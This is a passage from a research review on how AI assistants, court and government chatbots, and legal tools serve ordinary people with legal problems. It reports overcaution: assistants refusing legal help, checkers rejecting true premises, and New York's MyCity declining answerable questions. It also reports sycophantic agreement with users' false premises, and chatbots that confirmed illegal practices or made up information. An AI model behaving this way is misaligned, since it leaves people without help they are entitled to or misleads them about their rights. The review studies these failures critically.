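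Finally, she might ask for confirmation: "I told my Boston landlord about the leak two months ago and he did nothing, but I signed a lease saying he isn't liable. So I have to pay for the TV myself, right?" The answer should open with "Probably not" and then explain why the clause doesn't count. If it opens by agreeing that signed leases are binding, she may stop reading. She has already given her location and said that she told the landlord, so asking about either would waste her time. It would be more useful to ask whether she has a copy of her complaint, because the landlord may deny receiving it.

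### Correcting people who were right

Now suppose she asks, "My landlord has to pay even though my lease says he doesn't, right?" She is right. An assistant that assumes every request for confirmation contains a mistake might warn her that leases are legally binding and talk her out of a good claim.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares methods for catching false premises, such as telling a model to list a question's assumptions and check each one. The methods that caught the most false premises also tended to reject the most true ones. The researchers labelled 100 real chatbot questions and found a false premise in about 13%. At that rate, simply answering the question gave the best results overall.

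When Gemini 3 Flash used web search to check assumptions about general facts, it rejected 94% of the false ones but also 24% of the true ones. Suppose 100 people each ask a question that rests on one assumption, and 13 of the assumptions are false. The model would correct 12 people who were wrong and 21 who were right. Its corrections would be right more often than wrong only if more than about a fifth of the assumptions were false. On questions about cancer, it rejected 69% of the true assumptions, so more than about two fifths would have to be false.

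Legal questions may well pass that point on some topics. Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common in law than in chatbot questions generally. Many people are wrong about refunds and cohabitation, so an assistant has good reason to check a user's beliefs about either. It has less reason to doubt a tenant who says the landlord must repair the roof.

Accurate warnings can do similar damage. Two plain sentences of law restored the confidence of Furth-Matzkin's misled tenants, but they would probably have done much less after four paragraphs about the limits of AI and the need to see a lawyer the tenant cannot afford.

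## Do people understand their legal position better after asking an AI?

Nobody knows yet. No one seems to have published a randomised trial that gave ordinary people a legal problem, let some of them ask an AI assistant, and compared how well the two groups understood their legal position. Research on related questions suggests that people do better with a mostly accurate assistant than with none, and that they rarely notice when it is wrong. They probably gain much less if they start with a mistaken idea of the law.

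### Which advice people would act on

Many people were willing to take legal advice from AI before they had tried it. Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lay People's Willingness to Generate Legal Advice*, surveyed 150 people online but lost 45 responses to a technical fault. Of the remaining 105 people, 93% had used an AI chatbot. Only 17% of those users had asked one for legal advice, but 45% of all 105 thought they were likely to do so in future.

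People were most willing to ask AI about renting, with 58% likely to do so, followed by planning permission (55%), tax (53%) and traffic law (52%). They were least willing to ask about divorce (39%) and lawsuits (25%), perhaps because few expected to face either. In Curran and colleagues' test of four areas of law, the models made the most errors on housing, so people were most willing to ask about a subject that AI handled badly at the time.

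The survey was small, and saying that you would ask a chatbot is different from acting on its reply. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring whether people would act on advice, because it showed them real answers. The researchers wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a British legal forum, and collected answers from GPT-4o and three lawyers with expertise in those areas. One hundred adults in the UK each read nine AI answers and nine lawyers' answers. For each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it.

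Half of these people knew who had written each answer, and they rated the AI and the lawyers about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30 on a nine-point scale. The other half did not know, and they preferred the AI, by 7.23 to 6.74. The researchers repeated this version with 78 new people, who also preferred the AI, by 7.08 to 6.82. These gaps are small. It matters more that people felt fairly confident about acting on either kind of advice, although they had no way to check it.

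Another 110 people tried to tell the AI answers from the lawyers' answers, and did slightly better than guessing. If one of them read an AI answer and a lawyer's answer picked at random, they had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's as more likely to be a lawyer's work, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues could not say why people preferred the AI's answers. The AI's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read by a standard formula, so people may have mistaken difficult language for expertise. Another possible reason is that three of the 18 AI answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". The researchers removed these phrases only for the experiment that tested whether people could tell the AI's answers from the lawyers', so the phrases may have misled some people in the other two experiments.

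The researchers did not check the advice for accuracy, so the preference could have been for good or bad answers. In one of two worrying published examples, a person wrote that the council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence of permitted height normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area such as a national park. Someone who followed the AI's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

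In the other example, a person asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law", which is not the name of any British statute. GPT-4o repeated the name and explained what this law prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Both AI answers accepted what the person had written, which made them easy to follow and may have made them more persuasive.

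### What trials have found

The closest trial with ordinary users comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of an illness and had them use either one of three AI models, all now old, or any source they liked. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full description directly, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than people using other sources.

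Some of those users left out symptoms, much as the students in the LexPilot study by Zhang and colleagues left out decisive facts. A model that would answer correctly if given all the facts may therefore never receive them.

The trial on the subject closest to law tested charity caseworkers, who help people claim benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about California's food-stamp rules. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and whether they are disabled. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared these suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

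| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped a little on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers were often wrong without it. Near-perfect suggestions raised scores by 27 points. But the caseworkers who received them would have scored at least 96% if they had followed every suggestion, so they must have rejected many correct ones.

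Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. On these questions, caseworkers scored 38% with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. The largest drop was on the easiest questions, where a wrong suggestion cut the score from 75% to about 30%, which means many caseworkers missed questions they would have got right alone.

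Caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and this share did not change significantly with the chatbot's accuracy. People who don't work with these rules, such as a tenant in her first housing dispute, probably can't judge a chatbot's accuracy either.

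Unlike ordinary chatbot users, the caseworkers in the trial did not type their own questions, so they could not leave out a fact or include a mistake in the wording. The researchers also asked them not to use Google or any other tool, whereas a tenant can look elsewhere and has more reason to. But 37% of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading carefully, and tired people at home may do no better.

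People can also feel that they understand more when they don't. *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI tool that explains court judgments and links each explanation to its source passage. Sixteen Chinese readers without legal training used it on one judgment and read another as an ordinary PDF. With the tool they finished faster, found the work easier and felt they understood the decision better, but their scores on a comprehension test did not reliably differ. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result is a reason to distrust surveys that ask chatbot users whether they now understand their rights.

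In an informal comparison, the same readers also tried the chatbot DeepSeek alongside a different judgment. It helped once they had a question, but they still had to work out what to ask and check its replies against the judgment.

Better information may not lead to a better outcome either. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* describes a randomised trial of online help, without AI, for Arizona tenants facing eviction. The help was a link to a website where tenants could look up their case, research defences, sign up for reminders and fill in court forms. Overall, the link did not change how many tenants attended court or how their cases ended. Hispanic tenants who received it were more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that lets a landlord take back the home. Corporate landlords were less likely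 to drop cases against tenants who received it.

Subgroup results like these can arise by chance, and the Coalition has an interest in showing that self-help fails because it campaigns for tenants to have free lawyers. But the researchers noted that earlier trials of letters and texts to people in civil cases had found similar results. An AI assistant can do more than a website because it answers the person's own question. Only a trial of AI assistants can show whether this helps people in court.

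Such trials are starting. Researchers at Stanford's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab are running a randomised trial as part of their work on courts that people without lawyers can use, and new grants offer up to three years of support for testing promising ideas in real settings (Stanford, 2026).

### What Reddit users say they did

Until those trials have results, the best evidence on what people do with AI legal advice comes from their own accounts. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected posts made between January 2023 and January 2026 on six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI products. A keyword search found 10,289 possible posts, and the researchers kept the 153 in which someone described using AI for a real legal matter of their own. Those posts had drawn 5,341 comments and replies.

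ChatGPT featured in 90% of the accounts. In 77%, people had used AI to draft documents such as demand letters, complaints or court filings, and in 41% they had used it for legal research. A third of the accounts involved debt, consumer or money disputes, 26% involved family matters or inheritance, and 22% involved housing. An account could fall into more than one category.

Writers mentioned comparing the AI's answer with another AI model, a legal source or a professional in only 17.3% of the accounts. In 19.6%, the writer asked Reddit users about the AI's advice while there was still time to act on their replies. In at least 63%, the writer mentioned neither kind of check.

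Some of the checking was also weak. In 15 accounts (9.8%), people had asked several AI models the same question, and one described making the models "argue with each other". Comparing answers can expose an invented deadline, but not a mistake the models share.

The replies a person gets on Reddit depend on which forum they choose. About two thirds of the comments in the legal forums discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 11% in the AI forums, where a third were off topic. The legal forums had more than six sceptical comments for each supportive one, while the AI forums had 1.4 supportive comments for each sceptical one. But only about 270 of the 4,993 comments by real people were in the legal forums. Most of the reaction therefore came from people more interested in AI than in whether the law was right.

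People seem to have judged the advice by how it looked. Owens and colleagues conclude that most acted on it because it read like a lawyer's work and reassured them. This may well be true, but posts that don't mention checking the advice are only indirect evidence of why people trusted it. In one account, a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. The landlord may have given in to the letter's tone, so the waiver does not show that the letter was right about the law.

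Most people who reported an outcome were pleased. The study reports about 20 favourable outcomes for every harmful one, but its breakdown by type of opponent implies about 53 favourable accounts and five harmful ones, or 11 to 1. About 75 other accounts in that breakdown gave no clear result.

People describing housing problems reported a good outcome most often, at 44%. Those describing family and inheritance matters reported one least often, at 17%, and reported harm most often, at 7% (only two or three people). A deposit dispute may end with one letter, while a divorce usually involves many decisions, and the other side often has a lawyer.

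Outcomes also varied with the opponent. People reported a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes with another individual who had no lawyer and 46% of those with a company or institution, compared with 31% against the state and 26% against an individual with a lawyer. A good letter may help less when the opponent can pay a professional to answer it. The groups are small, though, and the 50% is nine people out of 18.

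The researchers found some sign of risk in nearly half of the accounts (46.8%). The most common was an assistant refusing to help (19.6%), followed by invented or incorrect law (13.1%) and illegal or harmful guidance (11.1%). These categories are the least reliable part of the study. Two doctoral researchers in law separately labelled a sample of the posts, and their risk labels overlapped by only about a third, compared with three quarters for checking.

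In 18 accounts, people had also used the assistant for emotional support. One person facing eviction found that ChatGPT had wrongly counted a caregiver's grant as income, but it also kept reminding them to contact a law firm that works for free. JUSTICE also found a need for emotional support in its British conversations, where some users said they felt "lost and powerless". It warns that training chatbots to be friendly and validating seems to make them more likely to make mistakes and confirm false beliefs. If so, a frightened person who asks for comfort and legal help in the same chat may get worse legal help. Owens and colleagues could not tell whether reassurance made people less likely to check the assistant's answers.

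These accounts cannot show how often AI advice works. People choose what to post, and they are probably more likely to describe a surprising win than an unanswered letter. The outcomes are self-reported, and some posts may be disguised advertising. People may also have checked the advice without saying so, which is why Owens and colleagues treat 17.3% as a minimum. Most chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey had also consulted other sources, but they may not have checked one against another. JUSTICE still plans to interview users about whether they acted on the replies.

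Harm is also harder to notice than success. A tenant whose assistant wrongly agreed that the landlord could keep her deposit will probably never find out, so she is unlikely to post about it. The ratio of good to bad outcomes reported on Reddit would look favourable even if such mistakes were common.

### How a mistaken starting point shrinks the benefit

A small calculation shows how much the starting point could matter. Suppose that a share p of people are right about their legal position before they ask an AI. A share t adopt the AI's answer, which is right with probability a, and everyone else keeps their original belief. The share who are right afterwards is:

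t × a + (1 − t) × p

Suppose 32% of people understand their legal position before asking an AI, which is the share of people in Furth-Matzkin's roof study who read the unenforceable clause and still gave the right answer. If 70% of people adopt the AI's answer and it is right 90% of the time, the share who are right afterwards is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.32, or 73%, more than double the original share. The 70% and 90% figures are invented.

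This assumes that the AI is equally accurate for everyone, but assistants often accept a mistake built into the question. Suppose instead that the AI gives the right answer to 90% of people who start out right but only 25% of those who start out wrong. Its average accuracy is then 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.25, or 46%, and the share of people who are right afterwards is 42%.

A test that used only neutral questions could give both assistants the same score of 90% and predict a gain of 41 percentage points in both cases, although the gain in the second case is only about 10. Tests of legal accuracy can therefore greatly overstate the benefit to people who misunderstand the law, unless some of the questions contain mistakes people actually make.

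Even so, 42% is better than 32%, and the people in the roof study could already search the web. An AI doesn't have to be very accurate to help people who are mostly wrong, because its answers to them only have to be right more often, on average, than their own. Similarly, Gosciak and colleagues found that even their least accurate chatbots raised the caseworkers' average score.

The benefit disappears where people already know more. The table applies the same invented figures to the employment and housing scores from the English and Welsh panel survey. Those scores include some lucky guesses.

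| Subject | Right before asking | Right afterwards, if the AI is equally accurate for everyone | Right afterwards, if it often accepts mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking roof with unenforceable clause | 32% | 73% | 42% |
| Employment | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| Rented housing | 71% | 84% | 71% |

On rented housing, the assistant that often accepts mistakes would correct about as many people as it misled, so it would do no good overall. On a subject that people knew better, it would leave them slightly worse off. The same assistant could therefore help with questions about an obscure lease clause but not with questions about ordinary repairs.

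The invented adoption rate of 70% matches the share of suggestions that caseworkers said they followed, but that share includes suggestions that agreed with what they already thought. Their scores give a better estimate. A correct suggestion raised their score from 38% to 73%, as would happen if 56% of them adopted it and the rest answered as they would have alone. A wrong suggestion lowered their score from 38% to 18.5%, which implies that 51% adopted it. With an adoption rate of 55%, the two results for the leaking roof become 64% and 40%. People who type their own questions may trust the replies more or less than the caseworkers did.

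The formula also assumes that people are as willing to accept an answer that contradicts them as one that agrees with them. If only half of the people who start out wrong accept a correction, while everyone else still adopts the AI's answer 70% of the time, the 42% drops to 38%.

The formula also doesn't measure confidence. In the 42% case, 58 of every 100 people would still be wrong after asking, and 36 of those 58 would have adopted an AI answer that agreed with their original mistake. A tenant in that group who might otherwise have phoned an advice charity to make sure may now think she has already checked.

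## Do tools built for legal questions serve the public better?

A chatbot that covers one area of law in one place can avoid some of the worst mistakes of general-purpose assistants, such as giving a tenant the law of another country. But it answers far fewer questions, and its answers go wrong if nobody keeps checking them. A tool isn't necessarily better because it is sold for legal work. In Vals AI's test, ChatGPT with web search did about as well as three products for lawyers. No one seems to have published a trial comparing how members of the public fare with a purpose-built tool and a general-purpose assistant on the same legal problem. The best evidence comes from tools launched by governments, courts and charities, and one of the best known of these failed.

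### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners find the rules that applied to them. The city built it on Microsoft's AI service and said it drew on more than 2,000 official web pages. Covering only one city and working from official sources ought to make a legal chatbot fairly safe.

In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's AI chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare circumstances. The chatbot made these errors even though the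 reporters had simply asked whether businesses could do these things, without assuming that they could.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city strengthened its warnings and told users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. A lawyer for tenants asked it whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, and it firmly answered no. The reporters then asked it the same question twice, word for word, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer received.

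The city later improved some of the chatbot's answers and also seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would take. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes the resulting problem. By then the chatbot was supposed to cover city services in general, but it often replied that it had no information on subjects such as business licences and cash assistance. When the auditors asked about business waste, it replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". People who write English as a second language would probably have got worse service.

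The city claimed that more than 95% of the answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated the city's figures for August 2025, counting every question asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also pointed out that 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer that July and August gave it a thumbs down. These ratings are limited evidence, because users asked more than 2,200 questions in those months and annoyed people are probably more likely to leave a rating. The city's method was worse, because it counted everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

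Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February and now sends visitors to its ordinary website.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's courts chose a much smaller subject for the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions only about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the tool uses only the court's own web pages and links to the pages behind each answer. It does not tell people what to do in their case or look at documents they have drafted.

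NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that a project planned for three months took more than fifteen. Early versions of the chatbot made up information whichever model the developers used, although they had told it to use only the court's material. When asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Test users also objected to the chatbot's condolences because they had heard enough of them from other people.

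The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because marking the answers by hand took too long. The 16 were a mix of questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that people were likely to ask. Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026), made for court managers, gives the number as 15 and says the team reached it after several rounds of correcting AVA's answers.

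A list of 16 questions is useful for noticing when an update breaks something, but it gives little information about how often AVA is wrong. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask and AVA got them all right, its true error rate could still be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect score on 91 random questions would lower that limit to about 3%.

The language model costs almost nothing to run. AVA's developer, Tom Martin, told NBC News that in one set-up 20 questions cost about 11 cents, or about $550 for 100,000. The expense is in paying people to check the answers, which they must keep doing because AI companies keep retiring the models AVA depends on. The court also lowered its aim for AVA. Stacey Marz, the court's administrative director, had wanted it to do what the staff of a court helpline do, but said the team was not confident that chatbots could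 work that way.

Limiting AVA to probate in one state removes the risk that it will give another state's law, but a widow who also asks about her late husband's lease has to go elsewhere for that answer. Her question may also fall outside those limits without her knowing it. If her husband owned a cabin in another state, for example, AVA has no information on that state's rules.

### Choosing the sources

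Limiting the sources is a separate decision that can take a little work or a lot, and AVA's team chose a method that takes a lot. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, court staff turned their material into checked question-and-answer pairs, which someone has to revise when the law changes.

Beagle Plus, a chatbot that the People's Law School in British Columbia launched in February 2024, updates its legal material daily and costs less than $200 a month to run. It covers people's legal rights more broadly than AVA. Its developers measured 70% accuracy with GPT-3.5 and 90% with GPT-4, then reached 99% by improving the search, filtering replies and having people with legal knowledge review them. If they kept measuring on the questions they were using to improve it, the 99% figure overstates its accuracy.

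Early on, it wrongly confirmed that private car sales are always final, a common misconception in British Columbia. The developers responded by refining the retrieval and adding human review. Vetted sources help less against a popular myth than they seem to, because a page that states the correct rule may never mention the myth, while the user's question repeats it. Someone has to know which mistakes people make and check the tool's answers for each one.

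Of the Beagle Plus users who gave feedback, 79% found it helpful. That figure may include some of the people it wrongly told that their car sale was final, so it doesn't show how often the answers were correct.

### Fixed questions written by a lawyer

Guided interviews are an older kind of tool that uses no language model. A lawyer writes the questions in advance, and the software uses each answer to choose the next question and to fill in a document. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) reports that one free American service, LawHelp Interactive, has produced more than a million sets of documents in each of the last several years.

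Guided interviews ask directly for the facts that people leave out. A guided interview asks every tenant whether they complained in writing, because the question is in the script, while a chatbot may not ask. It also gives the same document for the same answers. But somebody must write a script for every kind of problem and rewrite it when the law changes, and users whose situation doesn't fit a script get no help. The scripts can also be wrong. Lauritsen and Steenhuis, in *Substantive Legal Software Quality*, warn that the quality of such programs is uneven and hard to judge, and that users could come to serious harm.

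Guided interviews are also poor at helping people tell a story. In Washington State, a person seeking a court order against domestic violence answers a long series of precise questions, then gets an empty box in which to give a full account of what happened. Lauritsen and Westermann suggest adding a chatbot at that point. To test whether one could do the job, they wrote requirements for a letter to a landlord, a sale contract and an employment contract, then gave GPT-4o five flawed drafts of each. The model had to ask for whatever was missing and, once the researchers had answered, write a corrected version.

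All five letters to the landlord and four of the five sale contracts came out well. GPT-4o did worse on the employment contract, which had a fixed template with set wording. It asked the right questions every time, but only one of the five finished contracts followed the instructions. None of the 15 documents contained an invented fact. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the result supports a division of work in which the AI helps a person write the account and ordinary software produces the parts whose wording must not change.

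### Software that operates the website

A newer kind of system goes to the court's website and does the task itself. Tan and Benyekhlef (2025) built one, described in *LegalWebAgent*, that reads web pages and screenshots, then clicks, scrolls and types in a browser. They gave it 15 tasks based on the needs of people in Québec. Some involved finding information, such as whether a landlord may raise the rent without notice, and others involved finding the nearest rental dispute office or a legal clinic. In the remaining three, it had to fill in an online claim form or book an appointment.

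GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each completed 13 of 15 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 12, an average of 84.4%. All three filled in the claim form. Claude made both bookings, while the other two models made one each. DeepSeek failed its other booking after 50 repetitive steps on the booking page. No model could find a court judgment from its exact length and a two-week date range, though few tenants would need to do this.

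These results are encouraging but rough. The paper's description of the failures implies that GPT-4o and DeepSeek each failed three of the 15 tasks, but its totals allow for only two, and each task is worth almost seven percentage points. The claim form was on a practice site that the researchers built to avoid wasting public resources.

Success also meant that the system had followed instructions. If a tenant misunderstands the law and asks for the wrong form, a system that is perfect by this measure will fill in the wrong form correctly and submit it. A tenant who has to find the form herself may read the notes on who should use it. The more of the procedure a tool takes over, the more it needs to check whether the user understands her legal position.

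### When official guidance is too simple

The law is often too complicated for a short answer, and better technology would not remove this difficulty for government tools. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) studied the automated tools that American federal agencies offer the public and interviewed the officials who run them. They call it "simplexity" when guidance presents complicated law as if it were simple, without changing the law.

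Blank and Osofsky's main example is the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. This guided interview had more than five million visits in 2020. They imagine a student whose swimming scholarship requires her to take part in races and fundraising events. Her parents use the tool to find out whether the money is taxable. When asked how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform, they reasonably answer "All", and the result is that the scholarship is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would keep paying when the student could not compete, for example after an injury, but the tool has no question about this.

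The question about "services" requires a legal judgment that the parents aren't equipped to make, even though it looks like a question of fact. So fixed questions protect only people who can answer them without knowing the law.

The mistake can also go the other way. A car salesman asks whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree, and after a few yes-or-no questions the tool tells him that he can. The IRS has often fought such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. If it challenges his, he can't hold the agency to the tool's answer or use that answer as a "reasonable basis" defence against a negligence penalty. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled, but the IRS doesn't have to compensate the salesman.

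An answer that staff have approved can still be wrong for the person who receives it, but officials seemed not to see the problem. Some believed that users did not really rely on the tools. One told Blank and Osofsky that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because staff had approved all of it.

Blank and Osofsky argue that the harm falls mostly on people who can't afford a lawyer. A wealthy taxpayer pays for a written opinion, which can protect her against penalties even if it turns out to be wrong, while everyone else gets the simple answer. If that answer is too generous, an audit may catch the error, but if it is too strict, nobody tells the taxpayer that they overpaid.

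Still, plain guidance reaches people who will never read the statute. Wallace, in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government “Slop”*, largely agrees with Blank and Osofsky, but he also helps low-income people with their tax returns and thinks many tax rules can be made understandable to them only by leaving out details. Blank and Osofsky accept much of this. They note that some IRS publications run to hundreds of pages and that IRS staff answered only 11% of calls in 2021. Without a simplified answer, most people would realistically turn to a worse source or guess.

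Zelenak, in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, thinks the official tools do too little. In April 2025 he asked the IRS tool and the free version of ChatGPT whether someone who had sold magazine subscriptions should have received a particular tax form from the payer. The IRS tool had nothing on this common question, while ChatGPT's answer, that the form was required for payments of $600 or more, was correct. He expects agencies to avoid chatbots like ChatGPT because a wrong answer from an official one would humiliate them, as happened in New York. He also argues that if the answers are highly reliable, it hardly matters that people can't rely on them in a dispute.

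That last argument is right about most users, but the legal protection exists for the others. Zelenak's example also shows how quickly a correct answer becomes outdated, because Congress raised the threshold to $2,000 for 2026.

Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies let people use a tool's answer as a defence against penalties, give them a written record of the conversation, and warn them where the law is unsettled. The defence would help the salesman but not the swimmer's parents, who would pay the tax without disputing it. They need one more question in the interview, or a sentence telling them that athletic scholarships are often an exception.

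### Keeping a person involved

Some charities give AI tools to their advisers instead of the public. Caddy, which the British government's AI team developed with local branches of Citizens Advice, suggests answers to the charity's advisers while they help a client. Its rules, as listed by Stanford Law School, are that the client always speaks to a human, a supervisor reviews every AI answer, Caddy uses only approved sources, and advisers know when information comes from AI.

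Citizens Advice tested Caddy, an AI customer service assistant, in six local offices on more than 1,000 calls. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that 80% of its answers were good enough to pass to the adviser unchanged, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

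The 80% is the more informative result because it shows why the supervisors were needed. One answer in five needed changing, though some may have needed only better wording, and a chatbot that spoke directly to the public would have sent those answers out unchanged. The confidence figures are weaker evidence. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study could not tell an accurate chatbot from a poor one, so advisers may feel surer without being right more often.

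AI can also save advisers time on paperwork. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which a debt charity had AI draft more than 500 letters confirming what an adviser had told a client. Over 45% were ready to send, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. Drafting these letters is a safer use of AI than answering clients' questions, since the adviser already knows what the letter should say.

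Human review helps only people who get through to an adviser, and it depends on advisers continuing to use the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* found that use tended to fall over time in a 14-week pilot with benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles.

A cheaper arrangement is to let the chatbot answer and send the harder cases to a person. Blank and Osofsky want agencies to offer this automatically whenever a tool can't answer. But MyCity was most dangerous when it did answer, and a confidently wrong answer wouldn't trigger a referral. It would be safer to choose the triggers in advance, so that anyone who mentions an eviction notice or a court date gets a phone number whatever else the chatbot tells them. This also requires enough staff to answer the phone, and the IRS failed to answer most of its calls in 2021.

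### What a good test would include

A useful trial would give ordinary people a legal problem, let them type their own questions, and compare the purpose-built tool with a current general-purpose assistant and with existing help, such as a web page or a phone line. Each problem should come in several versions. In a trial of Beagle Plus, one buyer of a faulty car might ask what her options are. Another might say that private sales are final and ask how to sell the car for parts. A third might believe, correctly, that she could have a claim. Testing all three would show whether the tool corrects the second buyer's mistake without contradicting the third buyer, who is right.

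New York's auditors showed the value of asking the same question twice and of changing the spelling and word order. Testers should also count refusals, separately for questions the tool should answer and those it should decline, because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining anything difficult. Developers should not see the questions in advance, and testers should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

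Ideally, a trial would also follow what happens to people afterwards. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a British chatbot that gives housing advice from sources such as Shelter, a housing charity, and drafts letters to landlords and councils. It will measure whether the chatbot reduces the number of people whom councils have a legal duty to help because those people are homeless or about to be. This is a much better measure than user satisfaction, but it could mislead. A council accepts a duty only after someone asks it for help, so the number would also fall if the chatbot put people off applying, and it could rise if the chatbot taught them their rights. Recording how many people applied, and how many still had a home a year later, would show which had happened.

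## What has happened when people took AI answers to court?

Since 2023, the number of people suing in American federal courts without a lawyer has risen sharply, and more and more of their complaints read as if an AI wrote them. These plaintiffs don't seem to win more often than before. Federal court records show what happened after people acted, which accuracy tests can't. But they cover a small and unusual share of the legal questions people ask assistants. A dispute over a deposit, for example, usually goes to a state court or ends with a letter.

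### More people suing alone

For about two decades, self-represented litigants, people who conduct a court case without a lawyer, appeared in a steady 11% or so of federal civil cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which covers more than 4.5 million cases and excludes prisoners' petitions, reports that the share reached 14.5% in the fiscal year to September 2024 and 16.8% a year later. The number of such cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and was 41,490 in 2025, while the number brought by lawyers did not fall. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers only plaintiffs and reports a similar rise, from 11.3% before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards.

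Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to the same tools at about the same time. But the pattern fits that explanation, since self-representation rose most where the main work is writing a complaint, as in civil rights and consumer credit, and hardly at all in patent cases. A local change in court policy is an unlikely explanation, because the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022 in all but six states.

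Critics attribute the growth in self-represented cases to the economy and politics. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that household debt rose over the same years, that people who fall behind get sued, and that federal agencies have pulled back from bringing cases for ordinary people since early 2025. Debt doesn't explain the growth well, because people sued by creditors are defendants. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, and the number of cases where only the defendant was self-represented fell slightly. The agencies' retreat may have contributed in 2025, but the share had already risen three percentage points in the year before it.

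More people have gone to court without a lawyer during past hard times. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a 42% rise between 2008 and 2012. Both increases were smaller than the recent rise of 52% in two years. AI probably explains a good part of the recent increase, but nobody has shown how much.

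### How many complaints did AI write?

Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The last figure is 36 out of 200 complaints, so the true share could be from about 13% to 24%.

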